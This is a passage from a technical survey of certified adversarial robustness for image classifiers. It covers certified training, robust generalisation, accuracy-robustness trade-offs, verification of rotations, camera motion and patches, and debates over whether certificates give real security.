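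In return, the proofs cover nearly as many images as adversarial training protects in practice. At 8/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is about two points below EDAC's accuracy under attack. But one of the uncertified leaderboard networks mentioned earlier, which is from outside this benchmark, kept 70.69% accuracy under attack at the same radius.

The fronts of Kaulen and colleagues show how much standard accuracy can be gained by giving up some certified accuracy. At 2/255, moving from SABR's most certifiable network to one in the middle of its front raises standard accuracy from 79.90% to 81.96% and lowers certified accuracy by only 0.38 points. Gaining another 1.14 points of standard accuracy lowers certified accuracy by a further 4.08 points. At 8/255, interval training can reach 62.20% standard accuracy, 11 points more than its most certifiable network, but certified accuracy falls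 from 35.35% to 28.33%.

Whether certification justifies the loss of ordinary accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a share p of all inputs comes from an attacker who always fools the ordinary network, and who fools the certified network on every image without a certificate. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network then labels 91.27% × (1 − p) of the inputs correctly. AD-CERT at 2/255 is guaranteed to label at least 79.21% × (1 − p) + 65.08% × p correctly, which is higher once p exceeds about 16%. For SortNet at 8/255, the break-even point is about 47%. Below these break-even points, a certified network makes sense only where an error caused by an attacker does much more harm than an ordinary mistake.

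## From training points to new inputs

Training on the worst-case loss can give each training point a ball in which the label is constant and correct, but a classifier's users care about new inputs. To learn whether the label is constant around a particular new input, they have to run a verifier on it. The claim that most future inputs will be labelled correctly and robustly is statistical and rests on certified accuracy on a test set. If 10,000 test images come from the same source as the future inputs and played no part in training or tuning, then for any network, there is 95% confidence that the certified share of future inputs is at most 1.2 percentage points below the measured share.

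This estimate no longer holds if the source of the images changes. *CTBENCH* tested networks on MNIST-C, a set of digits with corruptions such as stripes and altered brightness. Certified training preserved more accuracy than ordinary training under every corruption except brightness. However, the networks with the highest certified accuracy were not reliably the most robust to corruption.

### A certificate that needs no label

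The correct label of a new input is usually unknown, so Wong and Kolter use the predicted label instead. They apply their dual bound to the margin of the predicted class over every other class. If all these bounds are positive, the input passes; otherwise, the system raises an alarm.

This test catches every adversarial example within the radius. Suppose an attacker changes a correctly classified image x by at most ε to get a misclassified image x′. The ball of radius ε around x′ then contains x, which the network labels differently, so no sound method can certify x′.

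The test also raises false alarms, either because an unaltered image lies near a change of label or because the bound is too loose. Wong and Kolter's error rates give a range for how often this happens. Their MNIST network mislabelled 1.80% of the unaltered digits, and 5.82% had no certificate for the correct label. The other 4.02% were therefore labelled correctly but would trigger an alarm. Some of the mislabelled digits may trigger one too, so the false alarm rate is between 4.02% and 5.82%. On SVHN, the rate is between 20% and 41%. With the ordinary MNIST network, the test would raise an alarm for at least 98.9% of unaltered digits.

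An attacker can also trigger alarms on purpose. In the small network with two ReLUs, moving the input from (1, 0) to (1, −1) leaves the label correct, with a margin of 0.5. But the ball of radius 1 around (1, −1) contains (2, −2), where the margin is −1.5, so the test raises an alarm. To rule out such alarms, the label would have to be constant within 2ε of the original input.

The network can give an input the wrong label even when the input passes the test. For example, a new input to the small network might be (1, −4), with a correct label that corresponds to a positive margin. The margin there is −2.5, so the network predicts the rival label. Throughout the ball of radius 1, the first unit is off and the second outputs between 3 and 7, so the margin stays between −4.5 and −0.5, and the certificate is valid even though the prediction is wrong. This can happen without any attack. Wong and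 Kolter observed that misclassified digits tended to lie closer to a change of label than correctly classified ones. A certificate is therefore some evidence that the predicted label is right, but not proof.

### Robust on the training set only

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a large network adversarially on CIFAR-10. Under attack, it correctly classified nearly every training image but only 47% of test images. Its standard accuracy on test images was about 87%, so its robustness generalised much worse than its accuracy. On MNIST, the gap between training and test robustness was small.

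Certified accuracy can show the same gap. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs, without altering the images between epochs. One network reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images, even at an L2 radius of 1, but did much worse on test images at every radius. It therefore had enough capacity to classify every point correctly in the balls around almost all training images.

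Schmidt and colleagues explain how this can happen with a model of two classes. The label y is 1 or −1, and a data point with d coordinates is

x = yθ* + σ × (standard normal noise)

where θ* is an unknown vector of length √d and σ is a small constant times d^(1/4). One training point is enough for high standard accuracy. The learner sets w = yx and labels new points by the sign of w·x.

For example, let d be 10,000, let every entry of θ* have size 1, and let σ be 5. The margin of a new point is then about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so fewer than one point in a thousand gets the wrong label. But an L-infinity attack on any linear classifier lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁. The entries of w are mostly noise and have an average size of about 4, so an attack with ε = 0.25 lowers the margin by about 10,200 and makes the classifier mislabel roughly half of the points. Averaging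 yx over four training points halves the noise in w. The attack then lowers the margin by only about 5,400, and the error under attack falls below 0.1%.

A robust classifier in this model needs a number of training points proportional to ε²√d, unless ε is very small. Schmidt and colleagues prove that with fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d points, any learning method's average error under attack is close to one half. A better algorithm therefore cannot close the gap between one point and roughly √d points, because the gap comes from the data.

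A second model shows that the gap depends on the kind of data. Every coordinate is 1 or −1 and matches a fixed pattern for its class slightly more than half of the time. Linear classifiers again need many training points to be robust. But rounding each coordinate to 1 or −1 before classifying undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single point is enough. Robustness may be easier to achieve on MNIST because its pixels are mostly black or white. Schmidt and colleagues found that adding a rounding step to a network gave nearly the best robustness then known at radius 0.1.

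Prach and Lampert construct a case with a much larger gap. All coordinates but the last are random signs, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination of signs. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ. Reading its sign gives perfect standard accuracy, but an attacker can erase that coordinate with a change of size δ. A robust classifier exists, since applying the rule to the other coordinates gives the right label, but a learner can find out the rule only by seeing each combination. With 1,000 training points and 17 coordinates, there are 65,536 combinations, and at least 98% of them never occur in training, so a learner under attack can only guess their labels.

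This is a worst case, because labels of real images do not follow an arbitrary rule, but CIFAR-10 resembles it in one respect. Prach and Lampert ordered the directions in pixel space by how much the images vary along them and removed the 512 with the most variation. The remaining directions contained about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network trained on them reached about 85% standard accuracy. An attacker can easily change an image by as much as images vary along these directions, so a robust network cannot rely on them.

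Each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raised certified accuracy on test images by about five percentage points, while longer training helped much less. Prach and Lampert report a best certified accuracy of 61.7% for their purpose-built architecture, at an L2 radius of 36/255. Even if the trend continued, reaching 92% would take six more doublings, or 64 times as many images. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) added up to ten million generated images and found that certified accuracy rose most for networks with a large gap between training and test accuracy.

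Regularisation can also narrow the gap between training and test accuracy under attack, but it doesn't always raise the latter. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) tested dropout, which switches off random units during training, on CIFAR-10. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, dropout cut the gap from 42.65 to 26.49 points and raised test accuracy under attack from 48.58% to 52.32%. With plain adversarial training, it cut the gap from 49.94 to 44.05 points, but test accuracy under attack fell slightly, from 43.51% to 43.07%.

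### A guarantee for the whole distribution

Wong and Kolter acknowledge that their method does not address generalisation. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) addresses it by applying robust optimisation to the distribution of the data instead of to each data point. The adversary may replace the true distribution P₀ with any nearby distribution P, and training minimises the highest average loss the adversary can cause.

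The Wasserstein distance between P₀ and P is, here, the smallest average squared Euclidean change to the images that turns P₀ into P without changing any labels. The Wasserstein ball of size ρ contains every distribution that the adversary can reach with an average squared change of at most ρ.

Searching over all these distributions directly is impractical, so Sinha and colleagues replace the limit on the cost with a penalty γ. For each data point x₀ with label y, they compute

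φ(θ, x₀) = max over x of { L(θ, x, y) − γ‖x − x₀‖² }

The adversary can move the point any distance but pays for it. A duality theorem connects the two problems:

highest average loss in the Wasserstein ball = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + average of φ }

Any single choice of γ therefore gives an upper bound.

The inner maximum is still hard to find for a general network, but it becomes easy to find if the loss is smooth and γ is large enough. Let K be the Lipschitz constant of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. If γ is at least K, the penalty curves downwards at least as strongly as the loss can curve upwards. The whole expression is then concave, so gradient ascent finds its maximum. However, a large γ permits only small changes. ReLU networks are not smooth, because their gradients jump where a unit switches on, so Sinha and colleagues use the smooth activation ELU.

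In a one-input example, the classifier has margin x and loss log(1 + exp(−x)), for which K is 0.25. At the data point x₀ = 1, the loss is 0.313. With γ = 1, the adversary does best by moving the point to x = 0.85, where the loss is 0.356 and the penalty is 0.022. If the distribution contains only this data point, 0.356 is also the highest average loss in a Wasserstein ball of size 0.022.

The population guarantee adds an error term for the limited number of training points, n. For bounded losses, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t) over the choice of these points,

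highest average loss in the ball around P₀ ≤ γρ + (1/n) Σᵢ φ(θ, xᵢ) + error term

for all θ, γ and ρ at once. This covers data that nobody has yet seen, which no number of certificates at training points can do. But with D parameters, the main part of the error term grows like √(D/n). For a million parameters and the 60,000 MNIST training images, √(D/n) alone is about 4.1, while guessing among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. Sinha and colleagues concede that the bound may be too large for security-critical use, and they leave the error term out of their plots. They also give a version for a labelled test set that needs no error term, but it applies only to that set.

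In the MNIST experiment, the penalised problem was strongly concave at 98% of the training points, so the inner maximum was reliable at most points but not all. The network resisted small attacks at least as well as networks trained with other adversarial methods, but it did worse than they did against large attacks.

The Wasserstein ball limits the average squared change, not the change to each image. With ρ = 0.01, the adversary could move every image by 0.1, or move one image in a hundred by 1 and leave the rest unchanged. The images share one attack budget, as in the support vector machines of Xu and colleagues. The guarantee therefore covers every attack that moves each image by at most √ρ in L2 distance, and many that move some images further.

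But the bound only limits the average worst-case loss. Any mislabelled input has a cross-entropy loss of at least log 2, so an average worst-case loss of 0.2 would imply that an attacker can fool the network on at most 29% of inputs, but not which ones. A certificate rules out a successful attack on one particular input and doesn't cover any others.

*Certified Robust Neural Networks* (Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys, 2023) later extended the approach with a distributionally robust loss designed to counter overfitting in adversarial training. The loss also addresses poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data.

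### Do accuracy and robustness conflict?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, construct a distribution on which no network can be both accurate and robust, however much data it is trained on. One feature is 1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. The other d features are noisy, and each has a mean of η in the direction of the label. If η is 3/√d, the average of these weak features gives the right label more than 99% of the time. With 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03, and an L-infinity attack of size 2η, or 0.06, can shift their means to those of the other class.

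Any classifier with 99% standard accuracy errs on at most 1% of inputs. The strong feature is wrong for 5% of inputs, so the classifier must follow the weak features on at least four fifths of that 5%. The attack makes the other 95% of inputs look exactly like these inputs, so the classifier labels at most a fifth of the 95% correctly. This limits its robust accuracy to 19%, no matter how much data it is trained on. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without an attack.

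The proof is sound, but it applies to images only if their classes overlap in a similar way. Yang and colleagues measured the smallest L-infinity distance between images with different labels:

| Data set | Smallest distance from test to training images | Smallest distance within the training set | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
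| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

A few duplicates and very noisy images were removed from the last two sets. In every row, the distances are more than twice the attack radius, so the balls around differently labelled images do not overlap. In the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, however, the noise makes the classes overlap.

Yang and colleagues prove that if any two points of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and robust to any perturbation smaller than r. It assigns each input to the nearest class, measured by the distance to that class's closest point. A point in one class is at distance zero from that class and at least 2r from any other. If it moves by less than r, it stays within r of its own class and more than r from any other, so its label does not change.

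Building this classifier requires knowing where all possible images of each class lie, not just the training images. Separation in a finite sample is also weak evidence that labels can be predicted. If a set of images are all at least 0.2 apart, the classes would be separated even if the labels were random. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy on the whole distribution, but they found no sign in these benchmarks of the overlap that the impossibility proof relies on.

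Prach and Lampert's construction lies between the two positions. Its classes are well separated and a perfect robust classifier exists, as Yang and colleagues would predict. With any realistic amount of data, however, a learner can achieve accuracy but not robustness. An experimental conflict between accuracy and robustness therefore does not prove that the two conflict in principle.

Part of the measured loss of accuracy also comes from the training methods. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) found that this form of certified training produced higher standard and robust error than adversarial training. A conflict in the data would constrain both kinds of training in the same way, so it cannot explain the difference.

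### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Network size may be another obstacle. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider functions with p parameters that fit n data points with d coordinates each. They prove that, under certain conditions, the L2 Lipschitz constant of such a function is at least of the order of

√(nd/p)

About n parameters are generally enough to fit n points, but the Lipschitz constant is then of order √d. Keeping it constant takes about nd parameters.

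The argument starts with random labels of 1 and −1 and data that satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is close to its average almost everywhere. Such a function can rarely be near 1 at some points and near −1 at others. If its Lipschitz constant is L, the probability that it fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters behaves roughly like exp(p) separate functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law. The estimate is nearly the best possible, because placing a small bump at each point fits the data smoothly with n(d + 1) parameters.

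Bubeck and Sellke also apply the law to real images, though they say this is speculative. They replace the number of pixels with a much smaller effective dimension, since images vary in fewer ways than their pixels could. For MNIST, this gives an estimate of one to ten million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy rose sharply at about 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. For ImageNet, the estimate is 10 to 100 billion parameters, more than the largest LipNeXt, which has two billion.

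The theorem is narrower than this comparison, because it applies only when some of the variation in the labels is noise and the function fits the training data more closely than the noise level. The bound does not apply to a classifier that doesn't fit the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke mention stopping training early as one way to get such a classifier. They measure fit mainly by squared error, although *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites an extension to common classification losses. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the isoperimetry condition, but its bound for arbitrary data is only of order √(n/p), which is no obstacle once a network has more parameters than data points. It also proves a bound of order n^(1/d) that holds for networks of any size. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images and 3,072 inputs, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so this bound has no practical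 effect.

The law concerns the fit to the training points, and Bubeck and Sellke leave open how it relates to robustness on new inputs. On CIFAR-10, Prach and Lampert's networks already fit the training images with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 but still fail on many test images, so their size does not currently limit them. They would probably need to be larger to fit a much bigger training set.

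## Why large images and real perception remain hard

Most of the networks described so far label small images, and their certificates cover small changes to pixel values. Extending these guarantees to the cameras on cars and aircraft is hard because the computation grows with the size of the image and the network, and because most changes in a real scene are not small changes to pixel values.

### How the computation grows

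Wong and Kolter's linear bound needs one pass through the network for each input coordinate, in addition to its passes for unstable ReLUs. An MNIST image requires 784 of these coordinate passes and a CIFAR-10 image 3,072, but a 224 × 224 colour photograph, the usual size for ImageNet, requires 150,528. The method sends an identity matrix with one row per coordinate through the network. In 32-bit numbers, this matrix takes up 2.5 megabytes for MNIST, 38 megabytes for CIFAR-10 and 91 gigabytes for the photograph. Wong and Kolter called the computation "completely infeasible" for ImageNet and suggested compressing the images first or using random projections.

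Later methods removed most of this burden. With random projections, about 50 passes are enough for an image of any size, although Wong and colleagues did not go beyond CIFAR-10. CROWN-IBP needs no passes for hidden units, and loss fusion removes the separate pass for each class (ImageNet has 1,000). For a seven-layer network on TinyImageNet, *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* reports 57 seconds per epoch for ordinary training, 112 for interval training and 163 for loss fusion. Without loss fusion, the linear bound ran out of memory.

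Low accuracy is therefore now a bigger obstacle than training time for images of that size. Gowal and colleagues used intervals to train a network with 1.8 million hidden units on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, which have 12,288 coordinates. As far as they knew, it was the first model with meaningful verified bounds on ImageNet. It labelled 16.0% of unchanged images correctly and had 6.1% certified accuracy at radius 1/255. Loss fusion later raised these figures to 16.2% and 8.7%. Both are well above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, but such a classifier is still too inaccurate to be useful.

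Loose bounds are a likely cause of the difficulty. Mao and colleagues calculated that bounds loosen as networks get wider and deeper. Training has to restrict the weights to compensate, which may explain why architectures that do well in ordinary training bring little benefit in certified training. With loss fusion on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 8/255, a plain seven-layer network reached 33.4% certified accuracy, while DenseNet, WideResNet and ResNeXt reached between 31.8% and 32.4%. On TinyImageNet, however, WideResNet reached 15.9%, compared with 12.7% for the plain network.

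Randomised smoothing and Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt both work on full-size photographs, but their guarantees are for L2 balls. Converting an L2 guarantee to an L-infinity one divides the radius by 388 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph.

### How small the certified changes are

Radii are easier to judge in grey levels. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a change of 1/255 is one grey level. The table shows how far an attacker inside the ball can move a single value, or all values by spreading the change evenly.

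| Guarantee | Largest change to one value | Change if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 0.3, MNIST | 76.5 levels | 76.5 levels |
| L-infinity 8/255, CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 8 levels |
| L-infinity 1/255, ImageNet at 64 × 64 | 1 level | 1 level |
| L2 36/255, CIFAR-10 | 36 levels | 0.65 levels |
| L2 36/255, ImageNet at 224 × 224 | 36 levels | 0.09 levels |
| L2 1, ImageNet at 224 × 224 | 255 levels | 0.66 levels |

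The three L2 guarantees do not cover brightening every pixel by one grey level, a change nobody would see. This change has an L2 size of 55/255 on CIFAR-10 and 388/255, or about 1.5, on the large photograph.

But an attacker has no reason to spread the change evenly. If the margin is linear near the image, the most damaging change of a given L2 size is proportional to the weights. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network's margin depends only on the 48 colour values in a 4 × 4 block of pixels, each with weight 1. Spreading a change of 36/255 over the whole image moves each value by 0.65 levels and lowers the margin by 31 levels. Concentrating it on the block moves each value there by 5.2 levels and lowers the margin by 249, eight times as much. On the large photograph, an L2 radius of 1 allows a change of ten levels to 650 values, or a change from black to full brightness in a single value. The certificate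 covers all these changes, so the even-spread figure of 0.65 levels understates the protection it gives.

Within an L-infinity radius of 8/255, a mid-grey value of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136. The whole image can become about 3% brighter, or neighbouring pixels can differ by an extra 16 levels, which looks like faint grain in a smooth area such as the sky. On CIFAR-10, these changes can have an L2 size of up to 1.74, twelve times the usual L2 radius of 36/255. But this radius excludes images with a dead pixel or a speck of dirt on the lens, because no value can change by more than 8 levels.

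### Rotations

When a camera turns slightly, edges move across the image and some pixels change from black to white. An L-infinity ball that contains the rotated images has a radius close to 1, so it also contains almost every other image, and no useful classifier keeps its label constant on it. A better perturbation set contains only the rotated images. For rotations of up to 10° in either direction, this set is a curve in the space of images, parameterized only by the angle.

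With norm balls, a certificate for a received image also covers the original if the change was within the radius. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) points out that this fails for rotations, because rotated pixels usually fall between grid points and their values must be interpolated. Shifting a row of pixels causes the same problem. If 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 is shifted by half a pixel, it becomes 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, and shifting that back gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0. The original is not among the shifted versions of the received row, so certifying all those versions does not certify the original.

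DeepG, a verifier for geometric changes, bounds every pixel by straight lines in the angle or shift. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe its three steps. Suppose that a dark line crosses a pixel as the image shifts by t pixels, so the pixel's value falls from 1 at t = 0 to 0 at t = 1 and rises back to 1 at t = 2. The lower bound comes about as follows:

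1. Evaluate the pixel at a few shifts and find the line that lies as close as possible to these values without exceeding any of them. Samples at 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2 give the values 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the best line is constant at 0.5. This is not yet a valid bound, because the pixel reaches 0 between the samples.
2. Bound how fast the difference between the pixel and the line can change. Here this Lipschitz constant is 1.
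3. Divide the range into sub-intervals. In each one, the difference is at least its value at the midpoint minus the Lipschitz constant times half the width. With four sub-intervals, the lowest result is −0.25 − 0.25 = −0.5, so lowering the line by 0.5 gives a valid bound of 0, which is exact.

With only one sub-interval, the bound in step 3 would be −1, which is useless for a pixel. The lines for all pixels depend on the same t, so a verifier such as CROWN can use the relation between the pixels, which separate intervals for each pixel would lose.

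DeepG solves a linear program for every pixel and refines the sub-intervals one at a time. Super-DeepG, which Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues built at Airbus and the French laboratory ONERA, replaces both steps with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) introduced another approach, CGT, which trains networks for a very fast verifier called FGV. FGV encloses the pixels in plain intervals and makes up for the lost precision by cutting the range of angles into tiny pieces, 100,000 for CIFAR-10. The table compares the three verifiers on rotations.

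| Data set and rotation | Network trained for | Verifier | Certified accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±30° | attacks | DeepG | 98% | 211 |
| MNIST, ±30° | attacks | Super-DeepG | 98% | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | attacks | DeepG | 65% | 2,390 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | attacks | Super-DeepG | 65% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | attacks | FGV | 23% | 44 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | FGV | FGV | 63.2% | 1.04 |
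| CIFAR-10, ±10° | FGV | Super-DeepG | 63.1% | 0.97 |
| TinyImageNet, ±5° | FGV | FGV | 13.1% | 0.79 |
| TinyImageNet, ±5° | FGV | Super-DeepG | 13.0% | 1.28 |
| TinyImageNet, ±5° | pixel changes | Super-DeepG | 18% | 3.7 |

FGV does well only on networks trained for it, just as interval bounds do for norm balls. Super-DeepG is faster than DeepG partly because of hardware, since DeepG ran on CPUs. The whole-number percentages come from only 100 test images, so the 18% on TinyImageNet has a standard error of almost four points. That result is still notable because the network had not been trained for rotations and, according to *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, DeepG did not scale beyond CIFAR-10.

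Smoothing can also certify full-size photographs against transformations such as rotation. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* adds random noise to the transformation's parameter, such as the rotation angle, instead of the pixels. This works especially well for brightness, because two brightness changes in a row add up to a single change, so the radius formula of ordinary smoothing applies to one number, the size of the change. The theorems that limit L-infinity certificates on large images do not apply, since the noise no longer has 150,528 coordinates. For rotation and scaling, the method also has to bound the interpolation error.

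*TSS* (2020) reports that smoothed networks reach 70.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet for brightness changes of up to 40%, 30.4% for rotations of up to 30° and 26.4% for scaling by up to 30%. An ordinary network kept only 18.4% accuracy when an attacker chose the brightness. When the attacker chose the scaling, however, the ordinary network kept 49.8% accuracy and the smoothed network 36.4%, so the smoothed network seems to be less robust to scaling despite its certified accuracy.

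### Camera motion on roads and runways

Rotating an image in its own plane leaves out perspective. When a camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, the pixel at a horizontal distance u from the centre of the new image takes its value from the distance

u₀ = f (f sin ψ + u cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − u sin ψ)

in the old one, where f is the focal length in pixels. For f = 500 and a turn of 1°, the centre moves by 8.7 pixels and a point at u = 100 by 9.1. A turn of one degree is thus a large change to the pixels, and it stretches the image slightly as well as shifting it.

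Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, derive such formulas for all six ways a camera can move. They assume a flat scene, such as a traffic sign or a runway, with nothing in front of it. They bound each pixel by sampling and correction, as DeepG does, but with two lines on each side, and pass the bounds to a complete verifier. The table shows the share of 100 test images per data set that they could certify on networks from earlier verification competitions. GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs.

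| Camera motion | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| roll, 0 to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| pitch, 0 to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| yaw, 0 to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| forward and back, 0 to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| sideways, 0 to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| up and down, 0 to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

On MNIST, widening the yaw range from 1° to 5° cuts the certified share from 76% to 25%, and at 10° it is 0%. On GTSRB, 178 of the checks ran out of time, so the zeros for traffic signs do not prove that every sign has a harmful camera position. Even a counterexample may not correspond to a real camera position, because the verifier is complete only for the set enclosed by the pixel bounds, which also contains images that no camera position produces.

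Durand and colleagues also tested a small classifier that detects whether a runway is visible, which could help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. They certified 16% of the test images when the camera moves by up to 10 centimetres and 1% when it turns by up to 1°. An approaching aircraft moves much further than 10 centimetres between two video frames. Nobody had trained this classifier for robustness, so the results describe an ordinary network and don't indicate what certified training could achieve. Durand and colleagues leave such training to future work.

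### Patches

A sticker on a traffic sign changes few pixels, but it can change them by any amount. A patch of 32 × 32 pixels covers 2% of a 224 × 224 photograph and contains 3,072 colour values. If these change by 0.3 on average, the L2 size of the change is about 17, far larger than the radius of any L2 ball in the table of grey levels. The natural perturbation set contains every version of the image with the patch at any position and with any content.

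PatchCleanser, a widely used defence, hides parts of the image with a fixed set of masks, chosen so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is. An image is certified if the network labels it correctly under every pair of masks. To classify an image, the defence first applies each mask alone. If all the labels agree, they are correct for a certified image, because one of the masks hides the patch. If a mask gives a different label from the majority, the defence adds each second mask to it in turn and accepts the different label only if it never changes. A wrong label fails this test for a certified image, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label.

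This works only if the network can recognise an object with parts missing. On GTSRB with a patch covering 2.4% of the image, *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) found that the original defence certified 1.7% of images with one network and 4.8% with another. Training the networks on masked images raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, and lowered the defence's accuracy on unpatched signs by 0.6 and 2.4 points. Each image takes 666 forward passes, one for each of the 36 masks and each pair of masks. The experiments used 2,000 test images and one training run per network. The certificates hold whatever the patch contains, but the tests used digital patches, not stickers photographed outdoors.

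Detecting the patch is easier than recovering the right label. A certified detector only has to guarantee that no patch can change the label without raising an alarm. For 32-pixel patches on ImageNet, *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports that its method, HiCert, correctly labelled and certified 70.1% of images using a vision transformer, compared with 64.9% for the best earlier detectors. These figures do not account for false alarms on unpatched images, which HiCert can reduce only by certifying fewer images.

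All these evaluations start from a clean test image and determine what a patch could do to it, but a deployed system may receive an image that already carries a patch. *MRCert* (2026) attempts to certify such images directly.

### Writing down what an image shows

A verifier needs formulas for the set of inputs and the required output, but nobody has a formula for the set of all images that show a stop sign. Robustness around a data point avoids this problem because a person labels one image and the specification assumes that the label stays correct throughout the perturbation set. This assumption is safe for pixel changes of up to 8/255, but it may fail for larger sets. Turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9, a patch can cover the number on a speed-limit sign, and thick fog can hide a runway labeled as visible. Someone therefore has to decide where the correct label changes and keep the set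 within that boundary.

In 2018, Wong and Kolter called for work to determine which changes a classifier should withstand. They cited manufactured glasses that fooled a face-recognition system and simple rotations that fooled image classifiers.

Engineers narrow the question by listing the conditions in which a system has to work, called its operational design domain. Camera angles and positions fit into such a list because they are numbers with a physical meaning, but snow and lens flare have no such simple formulas. One way around this is to use a model of the scene. Durand and colleagues describe earlier work that certifies robustness to camera motion using a point cloud, a set of measured 3D positions, and other work that represents complex changes in the internal coordinates of a learned model. The guarantee then covers only the changes the model can represent, which may not include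 all the real ones.

Text classifiers have the same difficulty. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* certifies them against replacing a limited number of words with synonyms. The proof covers every allowed combination of replacements, but the synonyms come from a fixed resource filtered by a language model. If the list includes a word with a different meaning, the specification requires the wrong behaviour.

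Object detection also makes the output harder to specify, because a detector returns a list of boxes rather than one label. The specification has to state how far a box may move and whether an extra box counts as an error, and if the camera moves, the correct box moves with it. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues want to verify runway detection. They have so far applied Super-DeepG only to classifiers and name detection as the next step. Networks that output a single number are easier to certify. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* does this by computing lower and upper bounds on the number, then reports the larger of the two resulting average errors.

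### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security", mainly because the input may already be the result of an attack, in which case the certificate protects the wrong label. They conclude that in a deployed system, only the absence of a certificate is reliable information.

*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) creates such certified attacks by constructing regions of adversarial examples and using ordinary verifiers to prove that the network misclassifies every input in them.

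But the conclusion goes too far when the attacker's change is limited, because a certificate is evidence against small attacks, though not against large ones. Suppose the network labels the original image correctly and the attacked image wrongly, each with a certificate of radius ε. The two balls cannot overlap, because an image in both would have two labels, so the attacker must have moved the image by more than 2ε. At ε = 8/255, this means changing at least one colour value by more than 16 levels. Even if the original has no certificate, the change must exceed ε, which is why Wong and Kolter's alarm test works.

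Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that always returns the same class, which is useless even though it has a certificate for every input. This is a good warning against just counting certificates, but such a classifier would have a certified accuracy of only 10% on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally common.

Their second argument is that an attacker can "negate" a certificate by working in a different norm. Their theorem supports only the weaker claim that the guarantee shrinks by a known factor. An L2 certificate of radius 1 on a full-size photograph still covers every L-infinity change of up to 0.66 grey levels. That is close to nothing in practice, so "negate" is nearly accurate for large images. There is no useful conversion for rotations and patches.

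They also warn that publishing certificates helps attackers by showing them which region around an input they need not search. This matters when the attacker cannot see the network's weights, since an attacker who has the weights can compute the certificates without help. The guarantee holds in either case. Their claim that interval methods need a lot of time and memory is partly out of date. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, interval training took two to three times as long as ordinary training and used up to about 2.5 times as much memory.

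The charge of security theatre concerns how users behave. Cullen and colleagues expect users who hear the word "guarantee" to neglect other protections. They compare this with differential privacy, where formal guarantees can be used as advertising, but they cite no study of people who use certified classifiers. The expectation is plausible, especially since a guarantee of 36/255 means little to anyone who has not converted it into grey levels.

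Defenders of certification reply that a narrow guarantee still improves security. Cullen and colleagues accept this but doubt that users will understand how narrow the guarantee is. Within the ball, a certificate rules out even attacks that nobody has invented yet, and it holds if the attacker knows everything about the network. The methods for norm balls are also useful for wider properties. For example, Super-DeepG treats a rotation as an extra first layer of the network, then uses CROWN or CROWN-IBP, both developed for norm balls, for the rest of the proof.
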